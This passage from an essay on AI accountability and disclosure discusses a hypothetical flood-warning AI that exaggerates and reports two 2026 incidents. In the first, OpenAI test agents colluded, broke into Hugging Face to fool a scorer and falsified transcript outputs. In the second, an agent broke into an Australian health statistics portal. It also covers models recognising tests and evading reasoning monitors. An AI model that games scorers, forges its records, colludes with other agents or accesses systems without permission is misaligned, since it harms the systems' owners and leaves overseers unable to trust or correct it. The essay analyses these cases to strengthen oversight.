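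The method would not necessarily expose the exaggeration in the flood warning, because the confession covers whether the model followed its instructions. If the owners had told the system to exaggerate, it followed instructions by saying "certain" and could honestly report no violation. For the confession to reveal the exaggeration, the owners would have to include honesty towards residents among the instructions, and the system would then be confessing to something they had decided to allow.

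Rewarding confessions also conflicts with holding someone to account. The training works because the model loses nothing by confessing, but accountability requires that someone may face consequences. The town could make the owners face them, but owners who get into trouble over their system's confessions have a good reason to stop asking for them. It would be safer to have software request a confession after every announcement and send it straight to the independent body.

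Investigators could also compare the confession with the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. That may be getting harder. In September 2026, OpenAI found that it was substantially less able to monitor the written reasoning of its new GPT-6 Astra model, Gizmodo reported.

Investigators can test an AI system's stated reason for a deception by running a copy of the system in different circumstances, which historians could never do with Roosevelt. Suppose the flood system wrote that it exaggerated because only half the town would heed an honest warning. Investigators could give a copy the same water levels but tell it that 90,000 people would heed an honest warning. If the copy still announced that a flood was certain, the stated reason would not be the whole explanation. The independent body would need the exact version of the system that made the announcement. Even then,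 the copy might recognise the test and behave better than usual.

### Agents that falsified their own records

Two incidents in 2026 show how disclosure after the fact works when AI systems have done something their makers did not want. Both left records that someone later had to find and interpret, though neither was a benevolent deception.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

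METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to OpenAI. They spent six days examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which shows that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. METR published its findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, which is far sooner than governments usually disclose secrets. Without OpenAI's records, outsiders could have reconstructed much less.

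The agents had also tampered with those records. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed ways to run one command while appearing to run another. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries of this kind. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output in the transcript is "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

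A hash chain would not have exposed "SPOOFTEST", because the output was already false when it entered the transcript. It would have been more useful for checking whether old messages on the main message board had been altered. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the old messages, but could not be certain. They could have checked the messages if OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the board every hour.

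Some agents also realised they could edit the logs in their own workspaces, but concluded that these were not the real record. A few tried editing them anyway, in case it helped. This is good evidence for keeping a system's log where the system cannot overwrite it. But agents also communicated outside the main message board, so even a copy of the board that they could not alter would have been an incomplete record. METR estimates that the data it had covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board itself.

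The agents did not seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning. The investigators are not sure why, but the agents may have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. If so, the reasoning was informative partly because the agents did not expect it to count against them. A flood system that knew its log would be made public in twelve months would have more reason to tailor what it wrote to future readers.

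The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed the list of questions with them, and could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI's security and its plans to prevent another attack were out of scope. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it, so they could not have tested its stated reasons on a copy. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it provided a second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first.

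METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It says the report notes any important redactions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. That concern is sensible for an investigator who depends on invitations, but a legal right to the records would remove the need for it. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

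The records were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had. If the flood system's log ran to millions of entries, residents would also need software to read it, which should probably come from someone other than the owners.

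### Eighty-three days

The second incident raises the question of whether anyone reads the logs in time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

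Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government released in November:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email, almost 36 hours later |
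| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the public about two weeks after it.

For up to 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI sent the email, the evidence was in its files but its security team had not documented the breach. The team found it while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling the agency. It may have had good reasons for some of that delay, such as checking what the agent had done. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all".

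A fixed deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If OpenAI had been required to report a breach within three days of documenting it, the agency would have learned of it at least 26 days sooner. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery can give a company a reason not to look for breaches, so the rule would also have to set how often someone must check the logs.

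OpenAI then emailed an address that Services Australia provides for public tip-offs, and staff found the message in a daily sweep. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, so even the injured party seems to have wanted some control over when the public found out. The public learned these details because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents and the government released almost 100 pages.

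The flood log could be released on schedule and still go unread in a council inbox. To prevent this, the town could appoint a reader in advance, pay her, and require the council to hold a hearing within a month of the release. The town could also let her read each entry as the system writes it. She would then learn of the overstatement within minutes, while there was still time to tell the residents, and she would need a rule for deciding whether to tell them.
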